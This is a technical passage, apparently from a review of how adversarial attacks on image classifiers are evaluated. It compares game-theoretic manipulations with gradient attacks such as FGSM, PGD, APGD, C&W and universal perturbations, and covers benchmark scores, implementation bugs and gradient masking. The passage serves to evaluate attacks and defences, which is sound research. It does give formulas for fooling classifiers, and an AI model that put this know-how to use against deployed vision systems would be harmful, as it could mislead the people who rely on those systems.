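where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest size at which the best attack brings robust accuracy to zero. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area that an attack would have if it never succeeded up to that size. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best attack on every image scores 1. Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 3, so attack A scores 1.4/1.5, or 0.93, and attack B scores 1.2/1.5, or 0.80.

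The formula in the paper has ρ(ε₀) where it should clearly have ρ, the clean accuracy. The notation ρ(ε₀) would normally mean the robust accuracy at size ε₀, which is zero by definition for the best attack. Putting zero into the formula would give attack A a score of 1.07 and attack B a score of 1.20, so the weaker attack would score higher. The paper's text also describes ρ as clean accuracy, and *AttackBench* draws an example in which ρ is 95% and ε₀ is 2.5.

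Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over several models, which prevents an attack tailored to one model from ranking first. Both scores can reveal weaknesses that are hidden when success rate is measured with no limit on perturbation size. For example, one library's version of an l1 attack succeeded on 98.8% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but its global optimality was only about 26%.

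The scores are relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so adding a new attack can change the ranking of old ones. Suppose we add an attack C that needs distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2. It becomes the best attack on every image and lowers ε₀ to 2. Attacks A and B now both score 0.58, so A loses its lead. How far a distance exceeds ε₀ also doesn't affect the score. In the original example, A would still score 0.93 if it needed a distance of 40 on the last image, but its mean distance would rise from 1.8 to 9.

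Each game-theoretic search ends with one α, which gives a single success rate at a single perturbation size rather than a curve of success rate against size. Chivukula and Liu varied λ from 0.1 to 20 and plotted F1 against it, but λ is the weight on the penalty for perturbation size, and two searches with the same λ can end with perturbations of different sizes. A curve would require the success rate and the size for each λ. The size should be measured from x' − x, because clipping can cancel part of α. Multiplying a finished α by factors between 0 and 1 would take less computation, but it may understate the attack's success at small sizes, since the search did not optimize α for those sizes.

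### Converting between norms and pixel scales

Two attacks may also measure perturbation size in different norms. For an image with n values, the l2 size of a perturbation lies between its l-infinity size and √n times that size. The images in the 2019 paper have 3,072 values, so √n is about 55, and a perturbation with an l2 size of 1 can have an l-infinity size anywhere from 0.018 to 1. Converting a limit between norms therefore gives a guaranteed range, but one too wide to rank attacks.

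If the perturbations are available, every norm can be computed exactly, but comparing attacks by one norm favours an attack designed to keep that norm small. An l-infinity limit does not restrict how many values an attack changes, so the perturbation tends to be large under l2. Since the 2019 payoff penalises l2 size, a gradient attack that also limits or minimises l2 is a fairer comparison.

The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the image format. Chivukula and Liu feed greyscale digits to a CNN that takes colour images. Copying a grey change into three colour channels multiplies its l2 size by √3, or about 1.7, although the picture looks the same. The mean squared error, which is the squared l2 size divided by n, removes this effect. But like the l2 norm, it can be the same for a faint change across the whole image and a strong change in one spot.

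### Latent shifts and pixel changes

The 2021 game penalizes the size of a shift in a VAE's latent code, which does not convert to pixel change at a fixed rate. Some transforms do allow such a conversion. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes images by coefficients for patterns of different positions and frequencies, and proves that a limit on the coefficients implies a limit on the pixel change, equal to the first limit times a constant. This works because the transform is linear. A VAE's decoder is nonlinear, so the same latent shift can change one image a lot and another hardly at all.

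The practical solution is to decode the shifted code and measure the change in pixels. A comparison with a pixel-level attack needs the change from the original image, because that is where the pixel-level attack has to start. This figure includes the VAE's reconstruction error. Measuring from the VAE's unshifted reconstruction instead excludes that error and isolates the change caused by the search.

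Pixel distance also exaggerates some changes that people would barely notice. If a vertical white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn from white to black and another 20 from black to white. The l2 size is √40, or about 6.3, and the l-infinity size is 1, the largest possible. This shift may be a small step in latent space, but it is a large perturbation by both norms. Converting to pixels gives the two attacks a common unit but discards the smoothness that the latent attack was designed to exploit.

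### Perceptual measures

Some papers report image quality instead. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), in decibels. At a fixed image size, PSNR contains the same information as the l2 norm of the perturbation. For an image with 3,072 values, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1 gives a PSNR of 34.9 decibels, whether it is spread over the whole image or changes a single value from 0 to 1.

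The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Faint noise lowers SSIM more on a plain background than in a busy texture, which roughly matches what people notice. This matters for MNIST because most of each image is plain background. But SSIM was not designed to measure how much freedom an attacker had, and moving a stroke also lowers it.

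SSIM and PSNR cannot substitute for a success rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks at five l-infinity limits, from 2/255 to 32/255, on CNNs and transformers (networks built on attention instead of convolution) using four sets of medical images. For the transformers, SSIM and PSNR fell as the l2 size grew, with rank correlations of −0.97 and −1.00. None of these three measures had a correlation above 0.11 with the success rate. The CNNs showed the same general pattern.

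Perturbation size may still affect attack success. When the attacker had full access to the transformers, the average success rate was at least 99.5% on every set of images, so larger perturbations could hardly improve it. Curl and colleagues also counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success, and they used models trained on general photographs without adapting them to the medical images. Errors that existed before the attack could therefore have raised the success rate at every perturbation size.

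### Matching perturbation sets by volume

Researchers can also compare limits by the volume of the set of perturbations each one allows. Kouni and colleagues needed this because their attack's limit defines an ellipsoid, while the attacks they compared it with had an l-infinity limit, which defines a cube. They chose the ellipsoid's size so that both sets had the same volume. They call this common practice and cite Araujo and colleagues (2020).

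Under the equal-volume formula, the radius of an ordinary l2 ball should be about 0.48 · √n times the l-infinity limit. With n = 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255, the radius is 0.84. Equal volume means that neither set contains more perturbations in a geometric sense, and the method works for any two shapes that have a volume.

Two sets of equal volume can contain very different perturbations. The l2 ball allows a single value to change by 0.84, which is 27 times the l-infinity limit. The l-infinity cube allows every value to change by 8/255 at once, for an l2 size of 1.74, about twice the ball's radius. A random point in the cube typically has an l2 size of about 1.0, so almost all of the cube lies outside the ball. An ellipsoid can differ even more from a ball of the same volume. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-widths of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but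 an attacker can move ten times as far along its long axis.

On standard ImageNet models that the attacker had not seen, Kouni and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 74.5%, against 33.6% for AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. Some of that gap could come from the better search and some from the shape of the ellipsoid. Reporting the l2 and l-infinity sizes of the perturbations that each attack used would help separate these two effects.

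Matching by volume fails for the 2021 manipulations. The attacker controls 50 shifts to the means and 50 to the variances, so the images reachable from one original form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a pixel space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. That surface has zero volume, so a pixel-level attack matched to it by volume would have a perturbation limit of zero.

### Whether the true label survived

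All of these measures assume that the original label is still correct after the attack. Chivukula and Liu's own examples raise doubts about this. The attack adds pixels to make a 2 "look like 8", changes the thickness and shape of a 3 to turn it towards an 8, and makes a 4 and a 7 look like 9s. If a reader would see an 8 in the altered image, a CNN that labels it 8 has made no mistake. The same doubt applies to the 2021 attack, because it moves the latent codes of one digit towards the average code of the other.

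Even under a small perturbation limit, some attacked images may no longer fit their original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and had people look at images that fooled their best classifier. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The classifier got 74% of the attacked images right, so these invalid images could make up a large share of the apparent successes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that saw two successful attacks within the same limit and chose the same wrong classes as the model. This is weak evidence, since the audience saw only two images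 and chose from a short list of answers.

Both results come from classifiers designed to resist attacks. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, earlier experiments found that images made by attacking ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is short. The 10% estimate is therefore more relevant to attacks on adversarially trained classifiers and shouldn't be applied to an undefended CNN.

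The direct way to test whether a perturbed image still shows the same thing is to ask people what they see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) had 330 participants judge whether images had been perturbed, at limits from 1/255 to 8/255, which tests only whether a change is visible. A person may spot the noise on a 2 and still read it as a 2, or see nothing odd about an 8 that used to be a 2. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) comes closer by having five annotators vote on whether the original and the altered image showed the "same item", but seeing the original tells them what they are supposed to find.

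A better test for digits would show each altered image alone and ask which digit it is. The choices should include all ten digits and "none", even if the CNN classifies only two. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) suggests that the labels people are given to choose from may partly explain why they can guess a machine's wrong answers. Mixing in unaltered images would show how often annotators disagree with the original labels without an attack.

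The annotators should also see images on which the attack failed. Suppose a CNN recognised 100 images of a 2 before an attack and now labels 40 of them as 8s. The annotators still see a 2 in 25 of these 40 and in 55 of the other 60. The apparent success rate is 40%. It falls to 25% if images that no longer show a 2 count as failed attacks, or to 31% (25 out of 80) if they are excluded. Excluding them can overstate the success of an attack that destroys many images. If an attack left no recognisable 2 in 95 images and fooled the CNN on the other 5, it would score 100%. Counting the altered images as failures avoids this problem, but their number should also be reported.

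A reference classifier can reduce the number of images that people need to check. This is a second network, trained separately on all ten digits and preferably with a different architecture. If it still classifies an altered 2 as a 2 but the attacked CNN classifies it as an 8, the original label is probably still correct. If both classify it as an 8, either the digit has changed or the attack has transferred to the second network, and only a person can tell which. People should also check a sample of the images to which the two networks give different labels, because a reference classifier can miss a real change of digit.

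## Gradient-based baselines and how to check that they ran properly

When a game-theoretic manipulation causes more errors than a gradient attack of the same size, the gradient attack may have been weak or its code may have failed. Both problems are common, so a comparison needs baselines of known strength and evidence that they ran properly.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in their work on why adversarial examples exist, takes a single step:

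x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, y is the correct label and ε is the l-infinity limit. The sign function turns each gradient entry into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack is designed to be fast and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

A linear classifier with two features can have the score s = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and predict "positive" when s is above 0. The input (0.6, 0.4) is positive and has a score of 0.4. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient with respect to the input is (−1.20, 0.40), and its signs are (−1, +1). An FGSM step with ε = 0.12 gives (0.48, 0.52), where the score is −0.08, so the classifier now misclassifies it. The score falls by 4ε because the absolute weights sum to 4, so any ε above 0.1 changes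 the prediction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, starting from a random point within the limit:

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

Clipping moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit and keeps all values in the valid range. Suppose PGD starts at (0.52, 0.42), with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.06. The first step gives (0.46, 0.48), but the first feature is 0.14 from its original value, so clipping sets it to 0.48. The score at (0.48, 0.48) is −0.04, so the classifier already makes an error. A second step reaches (0.48, 0.52), the same point that FGSM produces.

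FGSM and PGD give the same result here because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same signs everywhere. In a CNN, the signs change as the image is perturbed, and PGD can adjust because it recomputes the gradient at each step, unlike FGSM. For an l2 limit, PGD usually divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking signs, and it scales down the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds the limit.

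Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that taking the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, amounts to dividing each entry by its absolute value. The steps therefore don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks near the best point, and PGD can jump back and forth across it. On some simple convex problems, sign steps never converge.

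### APGD, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous step. At set checkpoints, if the loss has risen in fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps or progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. A targeted version targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, so it still counts as an untargeted attack.

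APGD often uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This division stops an overconfident model from distorting the loss. Because it uses the third-highest score, the DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. Chivukula and Liu's CNN separates only two digits, so neither form works on it. The plain difference between the two scores is a simple replacement.

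AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: APGD with cross-entropy (the standard training loss for classifiers), APGD with DLR, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and Square. FAB looks for a minimum-norm perturbation. Square uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, so the number of passes depends on the model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports 183 passes per image on a model that ended up misclassifying every image, and 7,566 on one that still classified 77% of them correctly.

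RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. RobustBench generally admits only models with usable gradients, deterministic outputs and no optimisation loop at test time, because defences without these properties often block gradient attacks without making the model more robust.

RobustBench still ranked models at one fixed perturbation limit per norm when Scionis and colleagues examined it in July 2026. They reran AutoAttack at ten l2 limits on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and 17 of the defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. The ranking compares defences, so it can't show which attack is best, but its models are useful for testing an attack's code. If AutoAttack doesn't reproduce a model's published robust accuracy at the published limit, something in the set-up is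 wrong.

### Attacks that minimise the perturbation

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image and moves to the nearest point on that linear classifier's border. For the two-feature classifier, the step is −s · w / ‖w‖₂², where w is the weight vector (3, −1). This gives (−0.12, 0.04), with an l2 norm of 0.126, the smallest that reaches the border. In a CNN the border is curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation until the label changes and then stops, even if a misclassified point lies closer to the original image.

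The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) keeps looking. In its l2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max z_i, 0)

where z_y is the correct class's score and the inner maximum runs over the other classes. The second term is positive as long as the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. The attack follows the gradient of this sum, and repeats the search with different values of c to find one that causes an error at the smallest size.

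C&W is the standard baseline closest in form to the 2019 game. Maximising that game's payoff is the same as minimising ‖α‖₂ minus λ times the error rate. C&W replaces the error rate, which has no useful gradient, with a score difference that does. It also tunes c for each image, whereas Chivukula and Liu chose a single λ in advance.

Four newer attacks avoid C&W's costly search over c:

- DDN (decoupled direction and norm) handles only the l2 norm. It uses the gradient to choose a direction and sets the length separately, shrinking it by a small percentage after a success and increasing it after a failure.
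- FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends this idea to all four norms. After a success, it shrinks the limit towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and its adjustments get smaller over time.
- PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) updates the perturbation and the weight on misclassification together, so the weight grows while the classifier is still right. A separate "proximal" step reduces the norm, which lets the attack handle norms without smooth gradients.
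- σ-zero handles the l0 norm. A count of changed values has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of the count and resets very small changes to zero.

Suppose DDN is run on the linear example with the direction already right, a starting length of 0.2 and adjustments of 5%. The attack succeeds at 0.2 and after each of the next eight reductions, which bring the length down to 0.133. The ninth reduces it to 0.1260, just short of the 0.1265 needed, so DDN increases the length again. The best perturbation is then about 5% longer than necessary, and smaller adjustments would bring it closer to the minimum.

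PDPGD, a standard gradient-based baseline that Matyasko and Chau proposed in 2021, is also game-theoretic. They describe one player that chooses the perturbation and another that chooses the penalty for failing to cause an error. Although the second player is only a number inside the attack and the classifier never changes, the attack is still formulated as a game.

### What AttackBench found

*AttackBench* (AAAI 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet models. It reports 815 experiments in total, but the runs it lists add up to 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet). A wrapper around the model counted each attack's passes. After an attack reached the limit of 2,000 passes for an image, the wrapper returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could make no further progress.

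The table gives optimality scores as percentages. The averages cover all five CIFAR-10 models and use each attack's best implementation. *AttackBench* reports some of these averages, and the others were calculated from its results for individual models. The undefended model has its own columns because the manipulations also target an undefended CNN.

| Attack | l2, average | l2, undefended | l-infinity, average | l-infinity, undefended |
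|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 92.2 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| APGD | 92.9 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| DDN | 92.9 | 98.0 | – | – |
| FMN | 90.8 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| PGD | 83.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 96.9 |
| C&W | 81.8 | 96.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| PDPGD | 75.9 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 40.7 | 67.2 | 46.8 | 67.0 |
| FGSM | 38.2 | 45.5 | 62.9 | 56.2 |

PDPGD did better under l1, where it led with a score of 93.2, and σ-zero led under l0 with 98.4. On ImageNet, the leaders were σ-zero (l0), APGD (l1), DDN (l2) and targeted APGD (l-infinity), each scoring at least 98. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

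FGSM and DeepFool score far below plain PGD. FGSM's l-infinity score of 62.9 is the same in all five libraries tested, so it reflects the method rather than a faulty implementation. DeepFool's weakest implementations scored between 32.3 and 46.8, depending on the norm and library. A new attack could beat both FGSM and DeepFool by 30 points on average and still lose to PGD. Beating only these two therefore shows that an attack finds smaller perturbations than two quick approximations, but not that it is competitive with gradient methods in general.

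Such a win is even less impressive given how much computation the game may use. FGSM used about 60 passes per image in the benchmark, including the search for the smallest perturbation limit, while targeted APGD used about 1,200. With 3,000 candidates and 20 generations, the genetic search in the 2019 game may need 60,000 forward passes per training image, or 30 times AttackBench's limit on passes. The resulting α can then be added to any number of test images without further searching, whereas a per-image attack must be run again for each one. Even so, a search of that size should at least be compared with a baseline that has used its full allowance of passes.

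AttackBench's designers also planned a leaderboard on its project website that would add new attacks without rerunning the old ones. The larger change since publication is the move from single attacks to combinations. Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes, chose them on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. They compared robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual perturbation limit. Under l2, robust accuracy against the largest set was as low as against AutoAttack or lower on all 13 models, and 1.5 percentage points lower on average. Under l-infinity, it was an average of 0.2 points lower against AutoAttack.

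The l2 result matters more for the manipulations because the 2019 payoff penalises l2 size. The smallest set of l2 attacks combines PDGD (a close relative of PDPGD), ALMA (another minimum-norm attack) and a minimum-norm version of APGD. But all 30 models in the study were defended. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model in AttackBench, DDN or APGD alone came within about two points of the best known result, so a single well-tested attack may be enough for an ordinary CNN.

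### One attack, several results

Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. The l1 attack mentioned earlier that scored only about 26 on CIFAR-10 was APGD as implemented in ART, a widely used library. The original APGD code scored 90.9. *AttackBench* attributes the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra restarts use up the passes at one perturbation limit, leaving too few to try smaller limits.

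That is probably only part of the cause, because extra restarts should hurt under both norms. On the undefended model, ART's version scored 95.8 under l2 but 12 under l1. A likely second cause is that the original code has a special l1 version, which changes only some of the pixel values in each step and projects exactly onto the set of valid images within the limit. A general-purpose APGD with an l1 limit would lack both features.

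Results for simple attacks can vary just as much between implementations. On one adversarially trained model, an iterated form of FGSM under l2 scored 95 in the library Foolbox and 0.7 in ART. Some versions of C&W and FAB compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. These versions reach a limit on passes sooner, although the algorithms themselves are no worse.

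*AttackBench* announces five programming errors and describes three:

- The original code of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which searches along the border between classes, crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if an image has a label equal to the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox goes out of bounds in its l0 projection step and crashes.

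An attack can also fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes per image, and then returned. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, about the share of images that this model gets wrong without any attack. Yet *AttackBench* lists its l2 optimality on that model as 66.2, well above FGSM's 45.5. By the published formula, an attack that changes nothing should score 0, so the benchmark's program must have treated failed images differently. This problem has little effect on the scores for FGSM and DeepFool, which eventually succeeded on more than 90% of images, but a low or middling score means little without the success rate.

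Such problems undermined DeepSec (2019), a benchmark that ran 16 attacks against 13 defences. In a critique published the same year, Nicholas Carlini showed that several of its attack implementations were wrong and greatly understated the attacks' strength. DeepSec also computed its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on defended ones, and it averaged robustness over attacks, although only the strongest attack against each defence matters. The objection to using examples computed on undefended models applies directly to the games, because testing the retrained classifier on manipulations computed for the original CNN shows only that it handles old attacks.

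### How a gradient attack can fail on a weak model

A model has masked gradients if its gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Suppose the two-feature classifier first rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves (0.6, 0.4) unchanged for any ε. But moving each feature by 0.16, to (0.44, 0.56), changes the rounded input to (0.4, 0.6) and the score to −0.4. The classifier is about as easy to fool as it was without rounding. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it only when testing the result.

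One of AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models has a subtler form of the problem. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient jumps whenever a small change to the image alters which outputs are largest. DeepFool scored about 1 on this model under both l2 and l-infinity, while AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.8 under both. FAB also failed. Like DeepFool, it locates the decision boundary with a linear approximation, which is nearly useless when the gradient jumps. A researcher who used only these two attacks would have concluded that the model was very robust.

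The loss can also make the attack fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the model's probabilities. With two classes, if the correct class's score leads by 20, the wrong class's probability is about 2 in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower its score becomes zero. At a lead of 110, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow.

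A loss based on differences between class scores avoids this. On ImageNet, *AttackBench* reports results of 36.2 (l2) and 39.1 (l-infinity) for the original APGD code with cross-entropy, against 95.9 and 97 for AdvLib's version, which uses the DLR loss by default. The loss is the suspected reason for the gap, but the benchmark didn't test it separately from the other differences in the code. Its table of leading attacks groups the two versions together under l2, which conflicts with the original code's result of 36.2.

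A more ordinary failure is running too few steps. Ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts at the original image can't use the full limit of 8/255. Mixing up pixel scales also weakens the attack. The 2019 manipulations use values from 0 to 255, while most attack libraries expect 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 applied to the larger scale allows practically no change.

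### Checks before the comparison

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends several tests that catch most of these failures. The easiest is to remove the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can change an image without restriction can turn it into a picture of something else, so the success rate should approach 100%. *AttackBench* uses this test too, but describes an attack as faulty if the rate is "different from zero", evidently a slip for 100%. FGSM on the rounding classifier fails this test, and so does the APGD version that returned after one pass.

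An attack can pass this check and still perform poorly. DeepFool in Foolbox succeeded on 100% of images under l2 on the model with jumping gradients, but still scored 0.9 because its perturbations were far larger than necessary. The success rate should therefore also rise steadily as the limit grows, and PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at each limit. If FGSM does better with its single step, PGD's steps are probably going wrong.

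More steps should never make an attack weaker, but they can appear to if the program returns its last perturbation instead of its best. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) reports this fault in several implementations. AttackBench corrects for it by keeping its own record of the best perturbation. Anyone running a library directly should do the same, then double the number of steps and see whether the result changes. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes increased average optimality by only 0.28 points under l-infinity and 1.12 under l1, which suggests that the search had nearly reached the best result those attacks can find.

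Pintor and colleagues also turned the diagnosis into six automatic indicators. Three flag zero or missing gradients, predictions that vary for the same input, and attacks that found a misclassified input along the way but didn't return it. The other three flag searches that stopped while still improving, attacks that worked on a substitute model but not on the target, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Varying predictions are easy to cause by accident, for example by leaving on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

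A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more. AutoAttack includes Square, a black-box attack, partly to check for this. The minimum-norm sets lack this check, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their collection, which contains only gradient-based attacks, can misjudge defences that obscure the gradient. Adding Square or the Boundary Attack would help.

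The same reasoning gives a direct test for the game-theoretic manipulations. An attack that perturbs each image separately could also use the shared α, so on the same frozen CNN, with the same images, norm and limit, a perfect per-image attack would fool the CNN on every image that α does. If α succeeds on an image where PGD fails, PGD has missed a perturbation that works. The researcher can start PGD from α on those images and keep the best result, or switch to a stronger attack. A higher error rate for α under these conditions is evidence of a faulty baseline, and it can't show that the game found something gradient attacks can't find.

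## Baselines that work under the same restrictions as the manipulations

A per-image white-box attack gives a rough upper limit on the errors that a perturbation of a given size can cause. A manipulation that causes fewer errors may still be a good attack given the attacker's restrictions, so a fair baseline works under the same ones. The 2019 attacker must use one α for a whole class and sees only the CNN's recall, while the 2021 attacker is limited to images that its VAE can generate.

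### One perturbation for a whole class

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a classifier err on most of the images to which an attacker adds it. Using one vector for all inputs is the only technical difference from a standard perturbation, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) points out. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the original algorithm, which builds δ out of per-image attacks:

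1. Start with δ = 0 and take a training image x.
2. If x + δ already gets a different answer from x, skip the image. If not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + δ across the border.
3. Add this change to δ, and shrink δ if it exceeds the limit.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until δ changes the answers on a chosen share of them.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute a single perturbation δ, with an l-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. Added to new photographs, δ changed between 78% and 94% of the classifications, depending on the network. When computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, it still changed over 30% of one network's classifications.

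Sharing a perturbation across images doesn't always weaken an attack. If a straight border separates two classes, the same direction is best for every image. For example, if five images of a 7 lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 from the border and perturbations are limited to 0.35, a per-image attack and a shared perturbation both move the first three across. The shared perturbation is weaker only where the border bends and different images need different directions. In real networks, these directions overlap substantially. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the directions for many images and drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 main ones. It changed 38% of the network's answers, compared with 10% for a completely random vector of the same size.

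The original algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead maximise the average loss directly:

(1/N) · Σ min(L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), β), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of images, moves δ in the direction that raises the average loss, and projects it back to the limit. The cap β matters because cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so δ could otherwise raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a few images.

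On MNIST, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, this method cut accuracy from 99.3% to 5.7%, while the original algorithm cut it only to 24.9%. The limit is generous. It allows an l2 size of up to 8.4 on a 28-by-28 digit, about 20 times the size of the example patch used earlier for the 2019 payoff. The optimiser also matters. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to between 13% and 14% with momentum or normalised gradients, but only to 42.6% with plain stochastic gradient steps.

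The closest gradient-based counterpart of the 2019 α is a universal perturbation for one class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that a single perturbation for all ten CIFAR-10 classes affected them unevenly and did not reduce accuracy on birds. When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy in every class dropped to about 10% or less. They add that nobody could use such perturbations in practice, because an attacker wouldn't know the true class of an incoming image. That objection doesn't apply to the 2019 game, where the attacker knows the class of the images it alters, much as a spammer knows which messages are spam.

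A perturbation built for some classes can harm others. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed one from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five and by 54 on the other 95. When they also optimized the perturbation to leave the other classes unaffected, the drops were 49 and 17 points. With only two digits, the side effect is probably smaller, because a perturbation that moves 7s towards the 9s usually moves the 9s farther from the decision boundary. The baseline should still treat the negative class as the manipulation did, or the two F1 scores will not be comparable.

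To match α, a researcher would maximise the capped loss over the same training images of the positive class, clip pixel values in the same way, and set the l2 limit so that the average change after clipping is no larger than α's. This baseline's one remaining advantage is that it uses the CNN's weights, which alone can be enough to construct an attack. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) compute a class-specific perturbation as a linear function of the weights, without any training images, and it fools ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images.

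### Retraining against shared perturbations

The whole 2019 game, including the retraining, also has a gradient-based counterpart. Shafahi and colleagues treat training as a two-player game in which the network lowers the average loss and a shared perturbation δ raises it. For each batch, the program updates the weights once and then δ once, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a universal attack rose from 9.2% to 91.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 93.5%.

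Benz and colleagues used one perturbation per class in the same procedure and reached 94.8% under attack. Their tables cover only attacks that use one perturbation for all classes, so they don't show how well the network resists a new class-specific attack, the kind the 2019 attacker would try.

Retraining on a fixed set of perturbations works much less well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for a network, trained it further on images that contained them, and then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The share of changed answers fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round raised it to 80.0%, and more rounds brought no improvement over the first. The retrained classifier in the 2019 paper also learns from a fixed set of manipulations.

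### Attacks that see only outputs

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. It attacks one image at a time and uses the score of every class. Its loss is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it works with two classes. The l-infinity version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value raised or lowered by the full limit ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, sets the change there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and keeps the new image if the loss falls. The squares shrink over time, and the attack stops once the image is misclassified. With the default setting, the first squares on a 32-by-32 image would be 7 pixels wide. The l2 version shrinks the perturbation in one window and enlarges it in another, so its total size stays at the limit.

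The annealing search of 2019 also makes random changes in squares, but it draws each value in the square independently. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a similar choice, giving every value an independent sign. This raised the average number of queries on an ImageNet network from 73 to 153. Convolutional filters respond more strongly to a uniform patch than to noise that partly cancels out within the filter, so the annealing search may be wasting many of its queries.

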